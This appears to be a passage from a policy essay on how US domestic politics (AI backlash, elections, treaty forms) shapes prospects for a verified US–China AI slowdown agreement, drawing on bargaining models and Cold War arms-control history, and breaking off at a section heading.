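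*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models how much a leader would concede to get a deal. A foreign power proposes a deal that requires concessions of size *x*, between 0 and 1, from the home country. The home leader gets θ − *x*² from the deal and 0 without one, where θ is how much the leader values having a deal. The leader will therefore concede at most √θ. In the paper's example, a hawk has a θ of 1/4 and would concede up to 0.5, while a dove has a θ of 1/2 and would concede up to about 0.71. In this model, if a realignment made the president value an AI slowdown deal twice as much, Beijing could extract concessions about 40 percent larger, such as looser chip controls or fewer inspections.

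### Demands that depend on China and demands that do not

Americans who oppose AI could demand limits that bind both countries, or limits on American companies regardless of what China does. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed a data centre moratorium of the second kind. Its aim, as quoted in an opinion column in The Washington Times, is to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders also wants international cooperation, and in April he held a forum on it with two Chinese AI experts.

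The simple game described earlier can show why the difference matters to Beijing. Treat its payoffs as yearly, and suppose that China still faces a domestic cost of only 1 for racing. If China signs a well-verified agreement now, it gets 0 a year. If it refuses, both countries race for a year until the next American election, and China gets −4. Let *q* be the chance that the election brings American restraint that does not depend on China. China could then race alone and get 3 a year for the next *n* years. If the election does not bring such restraint, China can return to the table and sign the agreement it refused. Waiting is better than signing if

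3*nq* > 4.

China should wait if the chance *q* is above 1/3 when the American restraint would last four years, or above 1/6 when it would last eight. This illustrates Fearon's argument that a longer future makes holding out more worthwhile.

A coalition that demands reciprocal limits reduces *q* to nearly zero. Beijing would know that Washington will race as long as China does, so Beijing would lose 4 by waiting. American voters would still give the president a reason to want an agreement and to keep it. By contrast, the more popular a coalition for unconditional restraint became, the less China would need to offer.

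Washington could discourage Beijing from waiting more effectively by writing reciprocity into law than by setting a deadline for its offer. A president under pressure to slow AI would find it hard to refuse the same agreement a year after the deadline, and Beijing would know that. Congress could instead pass a limit on training that takes effect only when China accepts a comparable limit with inspections, and that lapses if China stops complying. Rules that barely slow frontier AI development, such as safety tests, don't need a reciprocity clause.

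Polls are weak evidence of which kind of coalition is forming. Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent would put speed first. A Chinese official might take this as evidence that *q* is high, but support for safety rules is not the same as support for slower training.

### When do domestic constraints help?

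Researchers since Putnam have studied when Schelling's conjecture holds. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that most models assume a legislature will approve anything better than the status quo. Under that assumption, a legislature that hated the status quo would have no influence on the terms, because it would approve whatever the negotiators agreed. Humphreys instead lets legislators reject an acceptable deal because they expect a better one later. The legislature's constraint then helps the negotiator in a very wide range of situations, except when negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to divide.

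A Congress that hated the AI race could therefore still strengthen a president if its members were prepared to vote down a weak agreement. Impatience for a deal could remove that advantage, though, and this is a serious concern because officials who expected dangerous AI within two years would hesitate to spend one of those years on a second round of talks.

Both sides can also plead domestic constraints, a case that Tarar (2001) modelled in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*. Schelling warned that if both sides commit themselves to incompatible positions, neither can retreat. For example, Congress might insist on inspectors in every large Chinese data centre while China's security services refused to admit any. Schelling also noted that public opinion may bind democracies and totalitarian states to different degrees. Beijing can read American polls and count votes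 in Congress, so it can check an American negotiator's claim to be constrained more easily than Washington can check a Chinese one. Beijing can use the same polls and votes to see American weakness just as easily.

Most of the evidence that constraints help in practice comes from economics. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* found that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which often asks borrowers for painful reforms, demanded milder labour market reforms in loans negotiated in the six months before a democratic election. *International negotiations and domestic politics*, which covers IMF programmes from 1980 to 2000, found that democracies with stronger labour received less intrusive conditions. A study co-written by the political scientist Sophie Meunier credits the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutional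 arrangements behind its negotiators.

In the IMF cases, people at home opposed what the other side was asking for, much like Schelling's union members. These cases are good evidence that hawks in Congress could help a president resist Chinese demands, but poor evidence that hostility to AI would help, because people hostile to AI oppose what would happen if the talks failed. The IMF also wants its loans to succeed, whereas Beijing may not mind if an American president loses an election.

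Elections can even reverse Schelling's prediction. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) considers a government that favours a deal and an opposition party hostile to it. A foreign power may offer generous terms to help the government stay in office, but it has less need to do so if the opposition becomes so extreme that it is unlikely to win. A president seeking restraint might thus get better terms from China if the rival party were moderately hawkish and had a real chance of winning.

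Domestic constraints may also be looser than Schelling supposed. Survey experiments in *The Power of Compromise* (2020) support the argument that leaders can avoid much of the political damage from a compromise by proposing it themselves. If so, a president who says Congress would never accept a concession may be bluffing. Reiter argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that states making threats prefer flexibility to tying their hands. Flexibility weakens the kind of bargaining Schelling described, but conditional restraint requires some flexibility.

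### Is hostility to AI a gift to China?

President Trump said in August that China "could not be happier" with the opposition to American data centres, according to International Business Times' *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers* (2026). Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars makes the argument at more length in her Washington Times column. She writes that Chinese schools are expanding AI education while Americans debate whether to slow down. She cites estimates that China is only three to six months behind, and argues that with so small a gap, any American hesitation gives China a strategic advantage. She also finds it suspicious that Chinese experts at Sanders' forum warned Americans about an uncontrolled race while Chinese institutions kept accelerating.

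The best case for this view requires only that Beijing follow the news, not that it plot to stir up opposition. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap on whether voters would accept a data centre near them. Voters were evenly split in August 2025, but by the following May 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. If local refusals slow American construction, the US lead in AI could shrink without any Chinese concession. The stakes could be very high. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

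The claim that China caused the backlash is much weaker. Masley examined several reports of foreign influence and found mainly ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in Chinese state media, and fringe American groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. These groups had successfully opposed data centres in one or two places. Even if China had done more, most of the Americans who voted against data centres would still have had their own reasons.

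A government that races without public consent is also vulnerable, because voters can refuse the land, electricity and permits it needs. ChinaTechNews reports that US state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace after years of offering tax breaks. In Pennsylvania, developers seeking state permits must make legally binding commitments on matters such as energy costs, and must win local approval before the state will review their applications. Bessent himself gave AI companies a D-minus for failing to win people over, as Zhao (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

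This also weakens American leverage, because a threat to keep racing for years is less frightening if voters may block the data centres it requires. But companies are still building on a huge scale, so this weakness would probably matter more over five years than over one. For the next year or two, the critics are right that uncoordinated local bans help China more than they help an American negotiator.

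### What could the next president undo?

An American promise also has to survive elections, because officials and their aims change (the type shift problem). A president could commit the United States to restraint in four main ways.

| Form | Who has to approve it | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive promise | The president alone | The president can revoke it at any time |
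| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of both chambers over a veto | Congress has to pass another law, or a court has to strike the statute down |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | The president negotiates it and majorities in both chambers approve it | A president may try to withdraw, but laws that carry it out remain until Congress repeals them |
| Treaty | The president negotiates it and two thirds of the senators voting approve it | Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote |

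A treaty is much harder to enter than to leave. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in the Senate, which had approved it. A statute is harder for a president to escape, but by itself it is not a commitment to China, and a president who opposed it could enforce it half-heartedly. The most durable arrangement would probably combine an international agreement on inspections with a statute that limited AI training for as long as the agreement was in force.

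Such a statute would need to say who decides whether China has cheated. If the president alone could decide, the law would be almost as easy to escape as an executive promise, but if Congress had to vote first, the United States might respond too slowly. One compromise would let the president suspend the limits for 90 days and require Congress to vote on any extension.

### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, shows how a later president can undo an executive promise. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama called it "the strongest non-proliferation agreement ever negotiated", as Melnick and Smith recall, but he did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke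 a deal made this way "with the stroke of a pen". Trump campaigned against the agreement and withdrew from it in May 2018.

Iran accepted the deal despite the warning, presumably because even a few years of sanctions relief were worth having. A rival may therefore accept a promise it doesn't expect to last, as long as it gains enough in the meantime. But Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium early, while the United States kept the power to restore sanctions quickly. China would be unwise to accept a similar imbalance. If it dismantled data centres in return for an American pause, a new US president could end the pause in a day, but China would need much longer to rebuild.

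The withdrawal also shows how a leader can use accusations of cheating to justify leaving an agreement. Trump alleged that Iran was ignoring the agreement's terms, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was observing the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019. In 2021 it elected Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief in return for reviving the deal. Melnick and Smith argue that the American withdrawal helped hardliners like him win. In China, too, a broken American promise could discredit the officials who had argued for restraint.

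Obama did not have the 67 Senate votes he needed for a treaty, so the alternative to an executive promise was probably no deal at all. Trump could have withdrawn from a treaty too. A treaty would have made a difference mainly because many Republican senators would have had to vote for it, making it harder for their party to campaign on withdrawing.

### What happens to agreements when leaders change?

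New governments often try to change the international agreements they inherit. *Reelection and Renegotiation* gives several examples. Britain's Labour government reopened the terms of European membership in 1974, a year after the Conservatives had taken the country in. The Bush administration abandoned the Kyoto climate protocol in 2001, and Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate accord. The paper uses these cases to illustrate a model, and they do not show how often new governments break agreements. A change of government can also lead to new terms rather than withdrawal, as it did when Labour won concessions and Britain stayed in.

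In that model, a change of government does not have to prevent a deal. If the talks do not affect who wins the election, two governments reach an agreement whenever it benefits them jointly now, whoever they expect to hold power later. This works because the foreign government pays only while the other side carries out its part. An AI agreement could copy this by exchanging one month of American restraint for one month of Chinese restraint. If a new president withdrew, China would have lost little by cooperating, provided it noticed quickly and could speed up its AI development again.

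Timing matters more when the talks do affect the election. In the model, a government that favours a deal has more reason to sign as an election approaches, because good terms help it to win. A relatively hostile government signs only if the election is not too soon, because good terms would remove voters' reason to keep a tough negotiator and so help the friendlier party. Trump opposes slowing AI development, so if this logic applied to his party, he would be more likely to agree to restraint in 2027 than in the election year of 2028.

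Demanding terms can also make a deal less durable. In Melnick and Smith's main example, the foreign power can ask for a concession of 1/3 or 2/3. The dove would accept either, but the hawk would accept only the smaller. Suppose the dove signs at 2/3 and then loses to the hawk, who would rather have no deal than keep this one. The hawk can then threaten to leave and push the concession down to 0. If the dove had signed at 1/3, the hawk would have kept the deal unchanged. With their numbers, and counting only the years after the election, the foreign power does better with the smaller concession if the hawk has more than a 37.5 percent chance of winning. Beijing might likewise get more in the long run from terms that American hawks could accept.

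### Why both parties matter

A rival that worries about the next election should care more about the party most likely to break the agreement than about the size of the majority that approves it. Suppose Beijing thinks that each party has an even chance of winning the presidency in 2028. If Democrats strongly support an agreement and Republicans oppose it, Beijing might give it a 95 percent chance of surviving under a Democrat and a 30 percent chance under a Republican, or 62.5 percent overall. If both parties support it, but less strongly than the Democrats did in the first case, Beijing might give it an 80 percent chance whichever party wins.

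Stronger support among Democrats would hardly help. Even if a Democratic president were certain to keep the agreement, the overall chance of it being kept would rise only to 65 percent. Without more Republican support, that chance would reach 80 percent only if Democrats had about a 77 percent chance of winning the presidency, and few parties have odds that good two years before an election.

A rival can also learn about voters from the opposition's support. An opposition party can usually gain by attacking the president's concessions to a foreign power, so if it endorses them, its leaders probably think an attack would fail. Support from hawks is especially informative because people expect them to reject a bad deal. Melnick and Smith cite several studies arguing that moderate hawks are the leaders most likely to bring about lasting cooperation.

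Democrats and Republicans in the United States have some basis for agreement on AI safety rules. In the Gallup survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would keep such rules even if they slowed development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which support for guardrails was among the most bipartisan issues in the country. But that poll was commissioned by a campaign of artists and other creative workers who feel threatened by AI. Neither survey shows that Republicans would support an agreement with Beijing.

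From January 2027, with Democrats in control of Congress and Trump in the White House, an executive promise will be the easiest of the four routes, because Trump could make one without asking Congress. His promise would be more convincing than a Democrat's in one respect, because he has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. If Democratic leaders endorsed the promise, Beijing would have some reason to expect either party to keep it after 2028. But Democrats might refuse because they want stricter limits or do not want to give Trump a success before the election.

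A statute or an agreement approved by both chambers would need Trump's cooperation, though a statute could instead pass with enough Republican votes to override his veto. Either would be difficult to get, but a measure that passed this way would hardly be one party's project. A treaty would need the most Republican votes. If every senator voted and Democrats held 52 seats, at least 15 Republicans would have to join them. Divided government thus makes a formal commitment less likely, but Beijing could have more confidence in one that passed, because it would learn more from seeing which 15 Republicans voted for a treaty than from Democrats winning another ten seats.

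## Did domestic shifts make arms restraint credible in the past?

Domestic pressure has helped persuade governments to limit weapons they could have kept improving. But in four cases between 1958 and 1999, a sincere offer worked only when the rival also wanted restraint for its own reasons. The worst cheating happened under the one agreement where nobody could check compliance.

For each case, the table shows what changed in domestic politics, what the government offered, what it kept in reserve and how its rival responded. The third case includes two offers. Historians still argue about whether the domestic changes caused the outcomes.

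| Case | Change at home | Offer | Kept in reserve | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | American alarm over radioactive fallout | No nuclear tests in the air, under water or in space | Underground tests and readiness to resume the others | The Soviet Union signed and stopped testing in the air |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Scientists' opposition and a White House review | No American biological weapons | Defensive research, chemical and nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |
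| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | A new Soviet leadership | No Soviet nuclear tests | The ability to resume | The United States kept testing |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | The same leadership, and antinuclear movements in the West | No land-based missiles of intermediate range | Long-range missiles and those on ships and aircraft | Both sides destroyed their missiles |
| American test law, 1992 | Pressure in Congress as the Cold War ended | No American underground tests after 1996 | The right to resume if another state tested | Russia extended its own moratorium |

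### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

In February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised doubts about the safety of radioactive strontium in food.

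In the simple game described earlier, this alarm raised the domestic penalty for racing, but only for tests that put radioactive dust into the air. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, such as his "Atoms for Peace" proposal. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest in America and abroad convinced the administration that a test ban had to come first.

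The first attempt to stop nuclear testing was informal, with no treaty or inspectors. In March 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a unilateral halt, the kind of opening step that Osgood later recommended. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other nuclear powers did. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain hurried through some last tests and then stopped for nearly three years. Khrushchev, under pressure from his military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until the next spring to test in the atmosphere. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

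A treaty banning all nuclear tests failed over inspections. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Months later, US Air Force analysts reported that small tests would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

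American officials at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963, Kennedy would consider five or six, and Khrushchev had suggested two or three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so even a government that wanted the test ban had a reason to hide what it was doing.

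The negotiators therefore settled for banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. According to the history *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, they agreed on the text within ten days in July 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

Kennedy won those votes partly by promising to continue the arms race in other ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead, and they supported the treaty only on conditions. In *Letter to Senate Leaders*, Kennedy (1963) promised that underground tests would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". He also promised better detection of Soviet violations, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume tests in the air "forthwith" if the Soviet Union cheated.

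*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers can win support from groups with radically different aims by benefiting some soon and others later. The 1963 treaty fits this description. Parents got cleaner air immediately, the Joint Chiefs kept their tests, and supporters of disarmament could hope for a broader treaty. Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty would "inhibit, though it does not prohibit" the arms race, according to Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*.

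The broader treaty took another 33 years to negotiate. Burr and Montford conclude that the partial ban helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine. Protest gave way to apathy, according to *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980. Once the fallout stopped, voters had much less reason to punish a president for testing.

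Alarm over fallout explains why the two sides negotiated about tests and why they banned the kind that produced fallout, but not why they agreed in 1963, since the alarm was several years old by then. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to build a bomb, and Moscow worried about a West German one. Public pressure mattered again during ratification. Knopf's general findings and Burr and Montford's account both suggest that activists helped a sympathetic president get the treaty through the Senate.

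### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Experts influenced the decision to end the American biological weapons programme more than voters did. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, had encouraged more than 5,000 of his colleagues to sign a petition against such weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ran into Meselson at an airport while reviewing the subject. The National Security Council then agreed overwhelmingly that the weapons were unnecessary.

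Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, renounced all biological warfare and limited research to defence, though this could include studying offensive methods in order to counter them. It also directed the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' programmes. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, as well as chemical weapons for retaliation.

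Nixon gave up biological weapons that worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. But the United States had other ways to deter an attack, so it stood to gain little from better germ weapons and could fall behind without much danger. It had destroyed its stockpiles by the end of 1972, without waiting for the Soviet Union.

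The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the final American and Soviet text dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site checks. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme.

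That programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Seven or eight of its factories could together have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. In October 1989, almost eighteen years after the expansion began, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. The weapons could have reached Europe and China, but not the American mainland outside Alaska.

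Destroying a stockpile is about as credible a signal of restraint as a government can send, but the United States contradicted its own. American agencies had been feeding false information about germ weapons to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

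Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages did not cause the violation. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book he co-wrote, says the messages may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Either way, Nixon's decision had not changed what Soviet generals and scientists could gain from the programme. The situation resembles the case in the simple game where one side prefers restraint whatever happens and the other prefers to race.

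Later Soviet and Russian leaders also struggled to end the programme. British and American officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, though his military officials also habitually lied to him. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, promised to abolish it and dismiss the men who ran it, but they kept their jobs. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. This was a failure of governance capacity in a state programme that involved no private companies.

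### Gorbachev stops testing and nobody follows

Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, did not depend on competitive elections, so the coalition that mattered was a small group of officials and experts. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe the coalition's scientific side from their own experience. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who worked closely with American colleagues, became one of Gorbachev's close advisers.

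Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda. Time magazine reported that the administration began to listen in December, when Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States also stopped testing. National Security Archive documents show that in April 1986 he asked visiting members of Congress, "why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?"

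The administration still refused. Its spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Washington wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union had stopped, so better proof of Soviet sincerity would not have been enough to change its position.

The offer did have some effect on Congress. Velikhov agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. American scientists arrived in Kazakhstan with equipment in July 1986. In August, the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House, but they were promoting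 the project and may overstate that effect. The Senate did not support a halt for another six years.

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing ended much as a conditional offer should. A secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), counted 23 American tests during the moratorium, about one every three weeks, and warned that waiting longer might harm Soviet security. It proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and stopping again whenever the United States did.

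Gorbachev probably could not have waited much longer in any case. According to an American government analysis from August 1986, now in the Reagan Library, he was making unusual efforts to justify the moratorium to the Soviet public and might have been under pressure to resume testing. Unrewarded restraint can weaken the coalition that offered it, and his opponents could cite each new American test against him.

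### Who deserves credit for the missile treaty?

The missile treaty of 1987 had a longer history on the American side. Reagan's early talk of nuclear war provoked a mass movement for a freeze on both superpowers' arsenals, and about a million people rallied for it in New York on 12 June 1982. The movement never won a freeze, but Knopf finds that it made the administration open talks earlier than it had planned. His statistical study of the whole Cold War, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control.

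Congress gave the protest some force. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the administration got money for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles it wanted, and that the Senate demanded a serious commitment to disarmament in return for even those. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that he needed a respectable arms control policy to win the funds.

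Antinuclear feeling also shaped the American offer, known as the zero option. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the intermediate-range missiles the United States planned to send to Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, said the purpose was to make the talks fail while calming the public. Other officials denied this, but all the officials Wittner cites connected the proposal to antinuclear opinion.

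In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a missile deal include limits on Reagan's planned space defences. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled that it would have been "political dynamite" for the United States to back out after defending the zero option for years. This is unusually direct evidence that public opinion can make it hard for a government to abandon a promise of restraint, although Shultz was writing after the treaty had succeeded.

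Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not their warheads, because American officials thought checking the warheads' destruction would be too intrusive. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that most of the proposals for more intrusive inspections came from the Soviets, a striking change from Khrushchev's day. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

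Wittner credits public pressure for the treaty. George H. W. Bush credited military strength, and Wittner names John Lewis Gaddis among the historians who take a similar view. The timing partly supports Bush's view, because Moscow rejected the zero option when the American missiles were only planned and accepted it after they had arrived in Europe. Former Soviet leaders have denied that American power intimidated them, but they would have reason to deny it even if it were true.

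Others put more weight on the leaders. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes Gorbachev's moral revulsion at nuclear weapons, and Reagan's diary shows that he welcomed a Soviet proposal in January 1986 to abolish them. However, a Hoover Institution study finds that Gorbachev could override powerful institutions in preparing for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, but probably could not go beyond the negotiating points the Politburo had approved.

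Economic strain, another common explanation, gave Soviet leaders a reason to spend less on arms, but it does not easily explain why they welcomed inspectors or kept paying for dozens of biological weapons sites. Roald Sagdeev's committee of Soviet scientists had recommended cheap countermeasures to American space defences, so Moscow had an alternative to matching American spending.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of his book, notes that officials in both countries tended to dismiss such scientists as "amateurs". Their influence probably depended on a leader willing to listen, since Velikhov could do far more after 1985 than before.

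These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Western protest kept a generous American offer open, the missiles gave Moscow something to gain from the offer, and a new Soviet leadership was willing to accept it. The American freeze movement peaked five years before the treaty, so it could not have produced the treaty by itself.

The change in Moscow was also uneven. In November 1986, the same Politburo began discussing a plan to destroy its stocks of biological weapons while keeping the rest of the illegal programme. Gorbachev's government kept an inspected missile agreement while breaking a biological weapons agreement that inspectors could not check. An American who judged the whole leadership by its conduct on missiles would therefore have trusted it too much.

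### A conditional ban written into law

By 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American voters and officials had much less reason to fear falling behind in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing in October 1990, and France did so in April 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Many members of Congress wanted the United States to stop testing for a year, and they attached limits on testing to a bill that funded energy and water projects, so a veto would also have blocked that funding.

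President Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992, nine days after the most recent American nuclear test. On 13 October, Russia announced that it would extend its moratorium, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2003). The US law banned tests until July 1993, set conditions on any that followed, and banned them after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". The provision remains in the US Code (Counsel Stack, *Testing of nuclear weapons*).

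This law is close to the reciprocal statute that Congress could write for AI. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz says in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022) that it prompted other countries to stop nuclear testing. His claim needs some qualification, because the Soviet Union and France had stopped first. The law is better evidence that a conditional statute can turn a rival's pause into a lasting mutual one.

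Negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused President Clinton's requests to take it up. When the Senate voted in 1999, it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), leaving supporters 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. The coalition that had restricted American tests lacked the votes to make a permanent international commitment.

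The United States has nevertheless not tested since. The law cannot be the main reason, because by its own wording the ban ended when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Self-interest is a better explanation. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would respond to an American test with tests of their own and use them to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Since 1998, only North Korea has conducted a confirmed nuclear test.

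That restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025, President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Later statements by his officials did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions, according to the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025). Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Von Hippel and colleagues write that the administration has given no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

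### What might carry over to AI

Any lessons for AI from these cases are inferences. The cases are also few and overlapping, since most involve nuclear weapons and the same two rivals. But some of the problems are similar to those of AI restraint.

A partial limit is easier to agree on than a complete one, but developers will move their work to whatever it leaves out. A cap on pretraining could push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty pushed nuclear testing underground. A partial limit could also satisfy the public too soon. If Congress responded to anger about data centres with lower electricity bills and rules on water use, many voters might lose interest while companies kept training stronger models.

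Keeping options in reserve helped to win over sceptics. Judging by Kennedy's promises to the Senate, an American president might have to offer hawks concessions in return for an AI agreement, such as funding for security, monitoring of Chinese laboratories and a stock of chips ready for training. However, vigorous underground testing also let the arms race continue. Washington would have to define the reserve narrowly enough that maintaining it did not produce the next frontier model.

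The 1992 law offers a model for a reciprocity clause, but its trigger was crude. A test by any country would lift the ban completely, even if America's main rivals were still complying. An AI law with the same wording could release every American laboratory from its limits if a company in a third country broke them. Congress could instead name the countries whose violations would trigger a response, and make the response proportionate to the violation.

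Checks on compliance mattered in every case. Other countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear test, and inspectors can count missiles. Biological research is harder to judge from outside, and the Soviet Union ran much of its germ programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. AI resembles both, since large clusters of chips are visible but small experiments are not. An agreement that relied on good faith for the experiments would repeat the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention.

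### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments ran the nuclear and biological programmes in these cases. Kennedy could stop a test by giving an order to an agency he controlled, while an American president today would have to bind private AI companies with their own lawyers, investors and foreign offices. State ownership makes restraint easier to impose, though the Soviet biological programme shows that it does not guarantee obedience.

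AI also has paying customers. No company lost sales when the superpowers stopped testing nuclear bombs in the air, and Nixon could convert germ warfare laboratories without lowering stock prices. A slowdown in AI would cost companies and their investors money every month, so domestic pressure for restraint would have to be stronger, or the limits milder, than in the weapons cases.

In 1958, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe told the Eisenhower administration that a nuclear test ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages over the Soviet Union. By contrast, an AI leader that stops alone will eventually lose its lead, and even a mutual pause might help a follower that could use the time to copy the leader's methods.

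What counts as a nuclear explosion has hardly changed since 1963, so negotiators could write a limit that stayed useful for decades. A limit on training compute would need frequent revision, and each revision would give domestic opponents another chance to defeat the agreement.

Domestic pressure also took years to produce results. Nine years passed between the Lucky Dragon incident and the 1963 treaty, more than five between the freeze rally and the missile treaty, and six between the House vote against testing and the 1992 law. If a coalition against the AI race took as long, counting from the 2026 midterms, it would get an agreement between about 2032 and 2035. Nixon acted faster, in his first year as president, but he gave up weapons he thought the country could do without.

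## How has China responded, and what could bring it to accept?

During 2026, China agreed with the United States to talk about the dangers of AI, set up a channel for emergencies and keep humans in control of major military decisions. None of these commitments slows the development of new models. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering. In December, senior Chinese AI experts said that China should not hold back its own industry without good reason. Chinese objections concern both the terms on offer, which Washington could change, and American motives, which are harder to prove.

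### Three summits in seven months

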